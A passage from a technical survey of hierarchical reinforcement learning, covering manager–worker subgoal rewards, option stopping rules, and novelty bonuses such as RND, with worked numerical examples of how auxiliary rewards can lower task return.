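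Dayan and Hinton wanted to hide the task reward from the worker completely, but *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) lets the worker learn from both the task reward and a subgoal reward. The manager outputs a direction in a state space that it learns, and the subgoal reward measures how well the worker's recent movement matches the manager's directions. The worker maximises R + αRᴵ, where R is the task return, Rᴵ is the return from subgoal rewards, and α is a weight like the λ used for other auxiliary rewards.

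They tested both parts of this sum on Atari games. Agents whose workers received only the subgoal reward scored lower than agents whose workers received both. Agents with no subgoal reward, whose managers learned through the worker's gradients, scored lower still. In Gravitar and Amidar, scores rose with α over the tested range from 0 to 1, but in other games the best α could be lower.

HIRO, the system that Nachum, Lee and colleagues built, returns to the stricter rule. Every c steps, the manager picks a desired change g in the position of the robot's body and limbs. The worker's reward at each step is

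r = −‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the distance between the state it has reached, s′, and the one the manager specified, s + g. The manager earns the task reward from those c steps, and the worker earns none of it.

HIRO's best policies after 10 million training steps succeeded 99, 92 and 66 per cent of the time on three navigation tasks, where a single-level policy made almost no progress. In Ant Push, the task with the 92 per cent success rate, a movable block stands between a four-legged robot and its target. Walking straight ahead would push the block into a position where it obstructs the way, so the robot has to go around to the left and push the block aside. A reward for approaching the target would discourage that detour, as the distance penalty did in Trott and colleagues' maze, but a manager can set a subgoal to the left and reward the worker for going there.

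Recent systems keep the same division between manager and worker. *SCOPE* (2025) applies it to text environments. Its manager first learns to copy example subgoal sequences, then trains on reaching the final goal. In *S3* (2026), a continuous-control system, the worker still earns reward only for closeness to its subgoal, while the manager receives an intrinsic reward in addition to the task reward.

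### Relabelling old subgoals

When a manager and worker learn together, the manager's past experience can become misleading as the worker improves. Suppose that early in training the manager set a subgoal 5 metres ahead, but the worker moved 1 metre to the left. The manager's record now links "5 metres ahead" with the task reward the agent received on the left. A thousand updates later, the worker can walk 5 metres ahead, so the record no longer shows what reward to expect from that subgoal.

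HIRO corrects such records by relabelling, which replaces the old subgoal with whichever of ten candidates would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions. The candidates are the original subgoal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. In the example, HIRO would probably choose something close to "1 metre left". Without relabelling, it still did well on its easier tasks but did clearly worse on Ant Push and on Ant Fall, where the robot has to push a block into a chasm and cross over it.

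A simpler method, hindsight relabelling, records the place the worker reached as if the manager had chosen it. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared this method with HIRO's in a U-shaped maze, averaging over five runs. Both made learning faster than no relabelling, and HIRO's worked better.

Relabelling helps the manager learn more accurately what its subgoals lead to. It doesn't change the worker's reward, so it can't make the worker consider the rest of the task.

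### What a perfect worker can cost

*Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) constructs two environments in which an agent whose worker reaches every subgoal optimally still earns only about half of the maximum possible reward.

In one of them, the agent starts between two exits. A dependable path leads to each exit in H/2 steps, where H is the length of the episode. A shortcut takes two steps but leads to one of the exits at random. The agent earns more the sooner it reaches either exit, so the best policy takes the shortcut and earns H − O(1), which is H minus an amount that stays bounded as H grows. But a worker with the left exit as its subgoal would end up at the wrong exit half the time if it took the shortcut, so it takes the dependable path and the agent earns H/2. In an episode of 100 steps, that is 50 instead of roughly 98.

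The other environment is a long chain of states with an exit beside each one. The agent's first attempt to leave succeeds half the time. If it fails, the agent moves to the next state, where it could immediately try a different exit. But the worker's subgoal is still the first exit, so it travels to the end of the chain and starts again, by which time the episode is nearly over. The agent again earns H/2, compared with H − O(1). Letting the manager interrupt the worker would fix the problem here but not in the environment with the shortcut, where the worker never takes the risk.

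Chua and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the loss, which depends on how much the time to complete a subtask varies and how far the average time exceeds the shortest possible one. If actions within each region of the environment have predictable outcomes, both quantities are zero and perfect workers lose nothing. Dietterich's robot lost two steps even though its moves were fully predictable, but its Exit subtask covered two doors. Chua and colleagues give every exit its own subtask. Their theorem also assumes that rewards occur only at exits or in the region where the task ends, so it doesn't cover a worker that incurs penalties on the way to its subgoal.

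The same paper shows why designers accept such losses. In one family of tasks, an agent that doesn't know the hierarchy can lose more reward during learning than one that does, by a factor that grows as 2^(W/2), where W is the length of the longest subtask. If that subtask takes 20 steps, the factor is about a thousand.

Return can also be lost because the available subgoals are too coarse. If a subgoal specifies only the robot's position, the manager cannot request a particular posture or direction. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, bound this loss. Suppose that for every action in every state, some subgoal makes the worker produce nearly the same distribution of next states, so that the probability of any event differs by at most ε. Then the loss is at most

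2γR_max ε/(1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, for a single step. If the subgoals can reproduce every action's effect exactly, ε is zero and nothing is lost.

For realistic values the bound is loose. At γ = 0.99 it equals 19,800 × R_max × ε. Returns lie between −100 × R_max and 100 × R_max, so no policy can fall short of the optimum by more than 200 × R_max, and the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. A second theorem covers subgoals that last several steps. For ten steps the factor falls to about 2,070 and the threshold for ε rises to about 0.1, but each subgoal must then reproduce ten steps of behaviour.

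The bound has been more useful as a guide to choosing subgoals than as a guarantee. Nachum and colleagues turned it into a training objective for learning what subgoals should specify. On simulated robot tasks, subgoals learned this way worked nearly as well as subgoals given in the robot's true coordinates, while most other learned representations led to no progress.

### Subgoals out of reach

Real workers are far from perfect, and a manager can choose subgoals that its worker cannot reach. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as a practical difficulty.

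Wöhlke, Schmitt and van Hoof (2021), in *Hierarchies of Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Robot Navigation*, measured the effect of a manager overestimating its worker. Their simulated robot had to get from the top-left room of a four-room building to the bottom-right one. The manager planned a route over a grid of tiles and gave the worker one neighbouring tile at a time as a subgoal, and the worker earned reward only for reaching that tile. The shortest route led through the top-right room, where rough ground slowed the robot.

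A manager built on the assumption that every subgoal was reachable sent the robot across the rough ground, and the robot reached the goal before time ran out in less than 20 per cent of episodes. A manager that learned from experience where the worker ended up chose the longer route through the bottom-left room, and the robot reached the goal every time. Without the rough ground, the two managers performed about equally well.

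The difference doesn't appear in every task. In mazes with a four-legged robot, the optimistic manager did just as well, apparently because the robot could move in every direction about equally easily. In a parking task, where a car facing west can't drive straight to a tile north of it, even a close one, the learned model achieved more than 80 per cent success while almost every other method failed.

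Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, penalise unreachable subgoals directly. They measure reachability as the worker's final distance from the subgoal divided by its initial distance, so lower is better. A worker that starts 10 metres away and ends 3 metres away scores 0.3, while one that starts 5 metres away and ends 2 metres away scores 0.4. The method subtracts this ratio from both the manager's objective and the worker's reward, with a separate weight for each.

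On two robot tasks, the full method clearly beat versions that lacked either penalty. Removing the manager's penalty did more harm than removing the worker's. The weight on the manager's penalty needed some tuning, because the manager chose subgoals without accounting for the worker's abilities when it was too small, and chose easy subgoals and explored less when it was too large.

Luo and colleagues also derive a bound on lost return that includes their ratio, but it is too loose to guarantee anything at common settings. With γ = 0.99, subtasks of ten steps, optimal policies at both levels and every subgoal reached exactly, the bound is still about 72,000 times the largest reward, while the largest possible loss is again only 200 times that reward. The experiments therefore support the method much better than the theorem does.

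### Proofs and observations

The strongest evidence that subgoal rewards can lower task return comes from examples small enough to check by hand, namely Dietterich's rooms and the two environments by Chua and colleagues. In each, an agent that learned from the task reward alone could eventually do better. But these examples were designed to show the loss, so they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in practice.

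Experiments have produced much less evidence of dominance, which requires that an agent earn a lower task return than it would if trained on the task reward alone. In HIRO's navigation tasks and in the four-room building, single-level agents learned almost nothing, so they did not outperform the hierarchical agents. The failures in the four-room building also came from the manager's false assumption about its worker, and correcting that assumption alone fixed them.

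The Atari results are more compatible with the subgoal reward dominating the task reward. Single-level agents beat the feudal agents in Alien, Seaquest and Breakout. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that in Seaquest and Breakout an agent does best by pursuing immediate rewards, so a manager with a long horizon helps little. They did not test whether the subgoal reward itself caused the lower scores. Their comparison of workers with and without the task reward is the clearest evidence available that hiding it from workers hurts performance, but even in that comparison the subgoal reward did more good than harm.

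Luo and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk through a maze. When it followed subgoals set by HIRO, it easily lost its balance and fell. The worker may have pursued its subgoals at the expense of staying upright, or it may not have learned to walk well enough, since a fall also stops it from reaching its subgoal. The evidence is limited to four training runs and a picture of the robot's path.

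### What the remedies cost in reuse

A subtask policy that doesn't depend on the overall task is easier to reuse, but even reuse within one task has limits. Nachum, Lee and colleagues trained a HIRO worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps, then froze it and trained only the manager. In a task where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, this worked better than training both together. It worked worse in the harder navigation tasks, because different stages needed different ways of moving and the frozen worker couldn't learn them.

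Mixing the task reward into the worker's reward, as the feudal networks do, is the most direct way to train the worker to pursue the task. It probably makes the worker less reusable, since its policy reflects one task's rewards. Vezhnevets and colleagues didn't test this. They successfully transferred trained agents, but only to a version of the same game in which the agent chose actions more often.

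MAXQ counts pseudo-rewards only inside their own subtask, which keeps them out of the higher levels' value estimates and leaves the subtask reusable. However, a robot learning to leave a room can still choose the wrong door for its overall task. Correcting that choice requires either pseudo-rewards that fit one particular goal, which gives up reuse, or a separate subtask for each door, which preserves reuse but adds more policies to learn.

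Penalising the manager for unreachable subgoals keeps the worker's rewards independent of the task, so another manager could use the same worker. The manager is harder to reuse because it has adapted to one worker's abilities. The penalty also wouldn't fix the problem Dietterich found, because both of his doors are easy to reach, as are both exits in the environment with the shortcut. A perfect worker would score 0 on Luo and colleagues' ratio in every case, so the manager would receive no penalty and the task return would stay as low as before.

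## When a subtask or an episode should end

In Chua and colleagues' chain of exits, the worker's subgoal was reasonable when the manager chose it, but the rule for when the subtask ended caused the loss. Ending a whole episode raises a similar problem, because the agent receives no reward afterward.

### Interrupting an option

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave subtasks a general form that much later work uses. An option consists of a set of states where it may start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a function β(s) that gives the probability of stopping after an action leads to state s. Once the option stops, a higher-level policy chooses the next one. An option for opening a door might start wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option, with β = 1 everywhere.

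Suppose an agent in state s is partway through option o. Let Q(s, o) be its expected task return if it continues until o ends on its own, and V(s) its expected task return if it drops o and the higher-level policy chooses again. Under interruption, the agent drops o whenever Q(s, o) < V(s). Both values count only task reward, so a subgoal reward can't keep an option running.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent is walking to a landmark 4 steps ahead, from which the goal is another 6 steps. Continuing has a value of −10. Another option reaches the goal from the agent's current position in 7 steps, which has a value of −7, so interrupting the current option to take it saves 3 steps.

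Sutton and colleagues proved that interruption never lowers the return from any state, and raises it wherever there is some chance of a later interruption. If the agent interrupts once and then follows its old policy, it exchanges a return of Q for a larger return V at that moment. Nothing earlier changes, so the return can't fall. The same reasoning applies to each further interruption.

In their main example, an agent crossed an open area with seven options, each of which walked straight to a landmark. The trip took 600 steps when the agent went all the way to each landmark. With interruption, it cut the corners and took 474. The best route without options took 425, so interruption removed about 70 per cent of the steps the options had added, with almost no extra computation. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extended the idea to agents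 that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted return.

The proof holds only if Q and V are the exact values of a fixed higher-level policy. If the agent estimates that the 7-step option takes 12 steps, it walks on to the landmark and doesn't gather the experience that would correct the estimate. This often happens while an agent is still learning.

### Learning to stop from the task return

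In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) had the agent learn its own options, so the designer sets only the number of options. The agent learns the option policies, the stopping probabilities and the higher-level policy from the task return, without subgoals or extra rewards, so there is no auxiliary reward that could dominate.

The stopping rule depends on the advantage of continuing subtask o in state s, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s). Bacon and colleagues proved that the task return rises if the stopping probability β(s) goes up where A is negative and down where A is positive. An agent can therefore learn gradually when to interrupt a subtask.

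But A is rarely positive. If V(s) is the value of the best option in s, then A is zero for that option and negative for all the others, so updates can raise the stopping probability β but can't lower it. Suppose two options are worth about the same in some state, with estimates of 5.0 and 4.9. The update raises the second option's stopping probability. A few episodes later the estimates are 4.9 and 5.0, so the update raises the first option's stopping probability, and neither probability comes down again. In *The Termination Critic* (2019), Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues also name noise in the value estimates as a cause.

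The task return doesn't oppose this drift toward one-step options, since single actions are enough to solve any task. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports Atari experiments in which the stopping probability quickly rose to 100 per cent, so every option lasted one step. This isn't dominance, because the agent may score as well as before, but the designer doesn't get the lasting options they wanted.

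Training can also end with one option running the whole episode. In *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, Kamat and Precup (2020) trace this to the same update. If an option falls behind early, the agent soon stops using it, so it gets too little experience to improve. On simulated robot tasks, only one of option-critic's two options stayed in use.

### Rewards for carrying on

Bacon and colleagues slowed the drift by adding 0.01 to the advantage, so that β falls whenever an option's value is within 0.01 of the best. Harb and colleagues gave this margin a justification. Choosing an option takes computation, so they charge the agent a deliberation cost η each time it switches. The objective becomes

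task return − η × (expected discounted number of switches)

and the stopping rule uses A + η instead of A. An option now continues until another one is better by more than η. The table gives their scores on four Atari games when the stopping rule takes only the immediate charge into account.

| Cost per switch | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
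| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate penalty helped in every game. In Amidar, where the player moves through a grid of corridors, options lasted a long time and ended mainly at intersections. A second version, which also counts future penalties, gave erratic results. Its Asterix scores were 3,500, 6,800, 8,700 and 2,450 at penalties of 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. The variation probably reflects noise as well as the penalty.

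A deliberation cost is an auxiliary reward, and Harb and colleagues point out that its effect depends on how large the task's own values are. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) tested larger margins on a simulated robot that had to cross four rooms. Without a margin, options lasted 1.03 steps on average and the robot's shortest path took 31.4 steps. With a margin of 0.01, options lasted about 5 steps and the path took 32.0. At 0.08, options lasted 45 steps, the path took 50.4, and training ran to its limit of 500,000 steps. This meets both conditions for dominance, with long options as the auxiliary signal.

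*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that the agent learns for each state and option.

Harutyunyan and colleagues remove the task reward from the stopping rule altogether. Their Termination Critic trains each option to end in a predictable place, by minimising the entropy

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that ends in any of four places with equal probability has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, while one that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0. Any single end state would minimise H, and in a small test the method generally settled on the one that the option reached most often. The option policies still learn from the task reward, so there is no weight to tune.

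In a four-room maze whose goal moved every 20 episodes, this method concentrated stopping in small regions and learned better than the deliberation-cost method, whose stopping probabilities tended to end up at 0 or 1. The learning comparison didn't include an agent without options, so we can't tell from it whether predictable endings reduce task return. The objective assumes that every option eventually ends, and Harutyunyan and colleagues know of no general way to guarantee this.

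Kamat and Precup instead make options stop where they differ most. D(s) measures how much the options' action choices differ in state s, scaled so that its average over recent states is zero. Training then maximises the average of β(s, o) × D(s). This raises β in states with above-average diversity and lowers it in the rest, so β can't drift to 1 everywhere. In the four rooms, the options stopped mostly near the doorways. On simulated robot tasks, both options stayed in use and the agents outperformed option-critic and PPO, a standard algorithm without options, although they learned more slowly at first. But the method also changes the reward to (1 − τ) × task reward + τ × diversity bonus, so a designer can again set a weight, τ, too high.

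### A failure inside the options

All these remedies assume that the stopping rule matters. Liu and Jing test this in *When Do Options Help?* (2026) by comparing option-critic's learned rule with one that stops after every step. They first prove that the two rules behave identically if the higher-level policy and the stopping test use the same estimates, V is the value of the best option, and ties count as stops. No option is then worth more than V, so the agent always stops.

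But a learning agent also has to explore. Suppose its higher-level policy adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried, while its stopping test uses plain averages. Liu and Jing construct a case with a good option that gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, and a bad option that always gives 0.5. With probability 1/16, the first two tries of the good option both give 0, so its estimate is 0, compared with 0.5 for the bad option. Whenever the bonus would lead the agent back to the good option, the stopping test keeps it on the bad one, so it never returns and receives 0.25 less reward per step on average.

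Over T steps, the expected loss is at least (T − 2)/64. An agent that stops after every step loses at most about 64 ln T + 2, which is less than (T − 2)/64 once T exceeds about 44,000. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, which assumed exact values and a fixed higher-level policy. Stopping after every step also isn't always better. In another of their examples, the agent starts on the better option, and the same test prevents useless exploration.

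A third theorem shows that an agent that stops after every step is equivalent to an ordinary agent whose actions are pairs of an option and an action, so guarantees for ordinary agents also apply to it. For one algorithm, the total loss grows roughly as the square root of T.

Liu and Jing then ran option-critic 350 times per setting on a four-room grid. With a reward of −1 per step, agents with one, two, four and eight options needed 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps to reach the goal. When options had to stop after every step, the figures were 963, 822, 384 and 122, so the benefit of extra options doesn't come from running them for more than one step. When the only reward was at the goal, learned stopping reduced steps by 12 to 24 per cent with two options and increased them by 11 to 37 per cent with eight.

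Johnson and Weitzenfeld found that a robot with four options converged faster with learned stopping. It took 118,000 training steps, compared with 173,000 when options stopped after every step, and the final paths were equally long. Their test of different margins weakens this finding, because convergence was fastest (92,000 steps) without a margin, when options lasted barely longer than one step.

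Liu and Jing trace option-critic's failure to the options' own policies rather than to when options stop. In the original settings, a policy reacts too strongly to a first success. If an action looks better than average by 0.008, one update raises its probability from 0.25 to about 0.71, and if it looks better by 0.032, to more than 0.999. The agent then almost never tries the other actions in that state, and further updates shrink toward zero. Because early value estimates are poor, the action it settles on is close to arbitrary.

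A state is necrotic for an option if the option's policy has settled there on an action that no optimal policy would take, a problem called policy necrosis. In one version of the task, about 59 per cent of states were necrotic in a typical option, whether the agent had one option or eight. But where one of the eight options was necrotic, another usually was not, so the share of states that were necrotic in every option fell from 59 per cent with one option to 4 per cent with eight.

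To test the explanation, Liu and Jing took half-trained agents with a single option and made them choose a random action 10 per cent of the time for the rest of training. When tested without this randomness, these agents needed 55 steps to reach the goal, compared with 307 for agents that had continued as before, and all 350 runs improved. With eight options, the same change made the result slightly worse, with agents needing 60 steps instead of 56.

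These experiments used a single floor plan, though the failure also appeared with neural networks and a much weaker reaction to early success. Necrosis is easy to mistake for dominance because an option that keeps heading the wrong way may seem to be pursuing a subgoal reward when its policy has merely stopped learning.

### Loss from committing and loss from learning

Even an option with a good policy can reduce return if the agent has to run it to the end. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) divides this loss into two parts. An agent can either run each option to its end or choose again at every step, and its higher-level policy can be optimal for either way of acting. In the paper's grid example, where each step gives a reward of -1, the expected returns are as follows.

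| Higher-level policy is best for | Agent runs options to the end | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| running options to the end | −12 | −11 |
| choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that commits to its options in both learning and acting scores −12. If it instead chooses again at every step when acting, it scores −11 without any retraining. Reaching the best score, −8, requires a policy learned for choosing at every step. That same policy gets the worst score, −14, if the agent has to run its options to the end.

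The order of these four returns holds for every two-level hierarchy, provided that the option policies stay fixed. The general proof also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the task has at least some fixed probability of ending at each step. In deeper hierarchies, choosing again at every step is sure to help only if each lower subtask selects from subtasks that the task above it could also select. Otherwise, a choice higher up can reduce the return of the task in question, because the levels may have different rewards.

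Liu and Jing's experiments with option-critic in the four rooms showed both parts of the loss. With eight options and a one-in-three chance of a random move, agents that ran each option to its end needed 28.9 steps. The same agents needed 23.4 when they chose an option again at every step, and agents that had also been trained for this needed 16.8. Average results improved at both stages in all twelve settings tested.

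Evidence from simulated robots is weaker. For goal-conditioned agents, choosing again at every step raised the success rate from 49 to 72 per cent in one task, but by only two or three percentage points in three others. For agents with options in a running task, the gains were small compared with the differences between runs.

Agents that chose a new option at every step from the start of training did worse than agents that committed to an option. Liu and Jing therefore let the agent gather experience with committed options while it learns values for choosing again at every step. The benefit of commitment is hard to reconcile with their necrosis experiments. There, with eight options and a similar chance of a random move, agents that always stopped did better than agents that learned when to stop. Whether commitment helps an agent explore is therefore unsettled even for this small maze.

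### The value of an ending

Sutton and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which a terminal state leads back to itself forever with a reward of zero. Ending the episode is therefore worth 0, and the agent compares every other prospect with that value.

A positive reward per step therefore gives the agent a reason not to finish, as in the wandering example of the first section. A negative one encourages it to end the episode quickly, which can make failure attractive. Suppose the reward is −1 per step, the goal is 30 steps away and a pit that ends the episode is 2 steps away. Falling into the pit returns −2 and reaching the goal returns −30, so the goal is the better choice only if reaching it earns a bonus of more than 28. The same reward of −1 per step was harmless in the landmark example because only the goal could end the episode.

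A learned reward can introduce the same bias unnoticed. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is a function of D. Two common choices are −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, and ln D, which is always negative.

Both the positive and the negative reward can give a worse imitator a higher return. Suppose an expert finishes a task in 20 steps and an agent imitates it perfectly, so that D is 0.5 throughout. With the positive reward, the agent earns 0.69 per step, or 13.9 in total without discounting. An agent that circles for 200 steps with D at 0.2 earns only 0.22 per step but 44.6 in total. With the negative reward, the perfect imitator gets −13.9, while an agent that fails after three steps with D at 0.2 gets −4.8.

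Kostrikov and colleagues described this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). To correct it, they also train the discriminator on the state after the end, using examples from both the expert and the agent, so that this state has a learned reward instead of an automatic zero. If D is 0.5 there too, the agent that finishes after 20 steps continues to earn 0.69 per step and collects 138.6 over 200 steps, compared with 44.6 for circling.

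*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those that only keep training runs short. If the limit is part of the task, the agent's state needs to include the remaining time. A prize 5 steps away is worth something with 100 steps left but nothing with 3 left, and an agent that can't observe the remaining time can't tell these situations apart.

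If a time limit exists only for training, the algorithm shouldn't treat reaching it as the end of the task. For a robot that earns 1 per step for running and could run forever, every state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. If training stops each run at 1,000 steps and treats that as a real ending, the last state seems to be worth only 1. The robot may have been in the same posture earlier in the run, when it was worth nearly 100, so the algorithm learns from contradictory targets. Pardo and colleagues fix this by adding the discounted estimate of the next state's value at the cut-off, which gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

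This correction can expose a fault in an auxiliary reward. In the first section's example, with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.5 per step, wandering for 20 steps was worth less than finishing on the tenth step, but wandering forever was worth more. If the 20-step limit exists only for training, an algorithm that treats it as a real ending undervalues wandering and so hides the fault, whereas an agent trained with the correction learns to wander.

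### What stopping rules can fix

Interrupting an option helps when another available option has become better for the task, as in the chain of exits. It doesn't help if no available option does what the task requires. In Dietterich's two rooms, the Exit subtask led to the lower door. If Exit is the only way out that the higher level can choose, the agent will choose it again after an interruption, and the subtask will still be only recursively optimal.

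Interruption also relies on values that leave out the auxiliary reward. Suppose Murphy's footballer can shoot, which is worth 3 in task reward, or dribble, which is worth 1 in task reward and 4 in bonuses for touching the ball. If the values count only the task reward, the agent interrupts its dribbling to shoot. If they include the bonuses, it breaks off a shot to dribble, because dribbling is then worth 5. Testing more often whether to stop then only gives the agent more chances to give up a shot for the bonuses.

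If the auxiliary reward is a fixed bonus per step, the designer can remove its conflict with the task by adding a reward at the end of the episode. In the first section's example, an agent that finishes gives up future bonuses worth 0.5 × 0.99/0.01 = 49.5. If the agent receives this amount at every ending, the bonuses add up to the same total for every policy, and only the task reward differs between them. The agent has to receive it after failures as well as successes, just as the potential has to be zero at both kinds of ending in a shaped episode. This wouldn't have fixed the 1998 bicycle agent, whose reward depended on the direction of travel. A time limit would have capped that agent's total reward from circling, but each lap would still have added to it.

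## Novelty bonuses that distracted agents from the game

A novelty bonus should shrink as a place becomes familiar, unlike the shaping rewards in the earlier sections, which stay the same throughout training. The 1998 bicycle agent, for example, earned as much for riding towards the goal in its last episode as in its first. The novelty bonus is meant to lead the agent to the task reward and then shrink until only the task reward matters.

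Much of this work centred on one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. Random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). Most agents at the time explored by a rule called ε-greedy, which picks a random action a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. These agents rarely found any reward to learn from in this game. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that it was the only game on which DQN, an early neural-network agent, scored 0 per cent of the human average. Many researchers came to treat progress on Montezuma's Revenge as progress in exploration generally.

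### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state and β is the weight. At the hundredth visit to a state, the bonus is a tenth of what it was at the first. This doesn't work directly in a video game, where almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so N stays near zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced N with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be a screen's probability before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If the model simply counted, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for N gives

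N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.0200 to 0.0297, for example, the pseudo-count is 2. A screen that resembles many earlier ones gets a high pseudo-count even if that exact screen has never appeared before.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, so it was 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run went on to score 6,600 points consistently. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero. On a wider set of 60 games, a second learning algorithm failed to beat random play by at least 50 per cent in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

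### Predicting the next screen

Another way to measure novelty is surprise. The agent trains a model f to predict what will follow from state s and action a, and its bonus is the squared prediction error

‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is a list of features that a network extracts from the next screen. The error should be large in unfamiliar places and fall as the model learns. In one version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) of 2017, the network learns its features by working out which action the agent took between two screens. The features then mostly describe things the agent can affect.

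In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments. With ICM-style features, the agents outscored random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. OpenAI reports that in Bowling the agent outplayed agents trained on the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike. In Pong, however, the agent's rallies kept getting longer while its score stopped improving. The agent received a bonus for each bounce, whether or not it led to a point.

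The Pong agent had no task reward, so this isn't a case of the bonus dominating it. But both games show that this bonus rewards whatever is hard to predict, which only sometimes coincides with playing well.

### The noisy television

An outcome can be hard to predict without being new. If a feature is 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the model has trained on. An agent rewarded for prediction error could toss the coin forever. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. It is usually called the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent stays in front of a television showing static.

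Burda and colleagues tested how a television affects curious agents in a nine-room maze, where reaching the goal earned a single reward of 1. Without the television, agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training. ICM-style features didn't prevent the slowdown, because the agent could affect what was on the television by changing the channel.

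This is not dominance either, by the definition in the first section. Agents without the bonus never reached the goal, so the television only removed some of the bonus's benefit. The researchers had also not seen the problem in their game experiments, and built the maze to demonstrate it.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that was rewarded with a prediction-error bonus as well as the score in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus.

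The randomness came from the training setup, which repeated the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Suppose the agent has been standing still one step from a doorway and now moves towards it. It goes through with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays where it is. If d is the distance between the features of the two possible screens, even the best prediction has an average squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 × d², or about 0.19d². In the middle of a room, d is small because the two screens look almost alike. At a doorway they show different rooms, so the bonus there stays large however long the agent trains.

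This is the clearest case in these studies of a novelty bonus dominating the game score. The agent kept collecting a high bonus and earned about a sixth of the score it could have earned without the bonus.

### Predicting a random network

The same paper proposed a bonus meant to avoid the problem, random network distillation (RND). It uses a network f whose parameters are random and never change. A second network, f̂, learns to imitate f's output on the screens the agent visits, and the bonus is the imitation error

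‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

f always gives the same output for the same screen, even though the agent may not know which screen comes next. If an agent walks back and forth through a doorway, both rooms soon become familiar and the bonus fades. The table compares final scores on six games with rare rewards.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
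| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |

RND scored above the human average of 4,753 on Montezuma's Revenge, and its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. The prediction-error bonus badly hurt play in one game but helped in Venture, where it did nearly as well as RND.

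OpenAI's argument that RND is immune to the noisy television covers randomness in which familiar screen comes next, but not an endless supply of new images. If every burst of static is different, f̂ keeps receiving screens it hasn't trained on, and its error falls only as far as it can generalise from one burst to the next. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. RND's bonus was highest for watching television. Of the bonuses tested, only RND with an added memory module did better than training without a bonus, and the improvement was moderate.

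### Returning to danger

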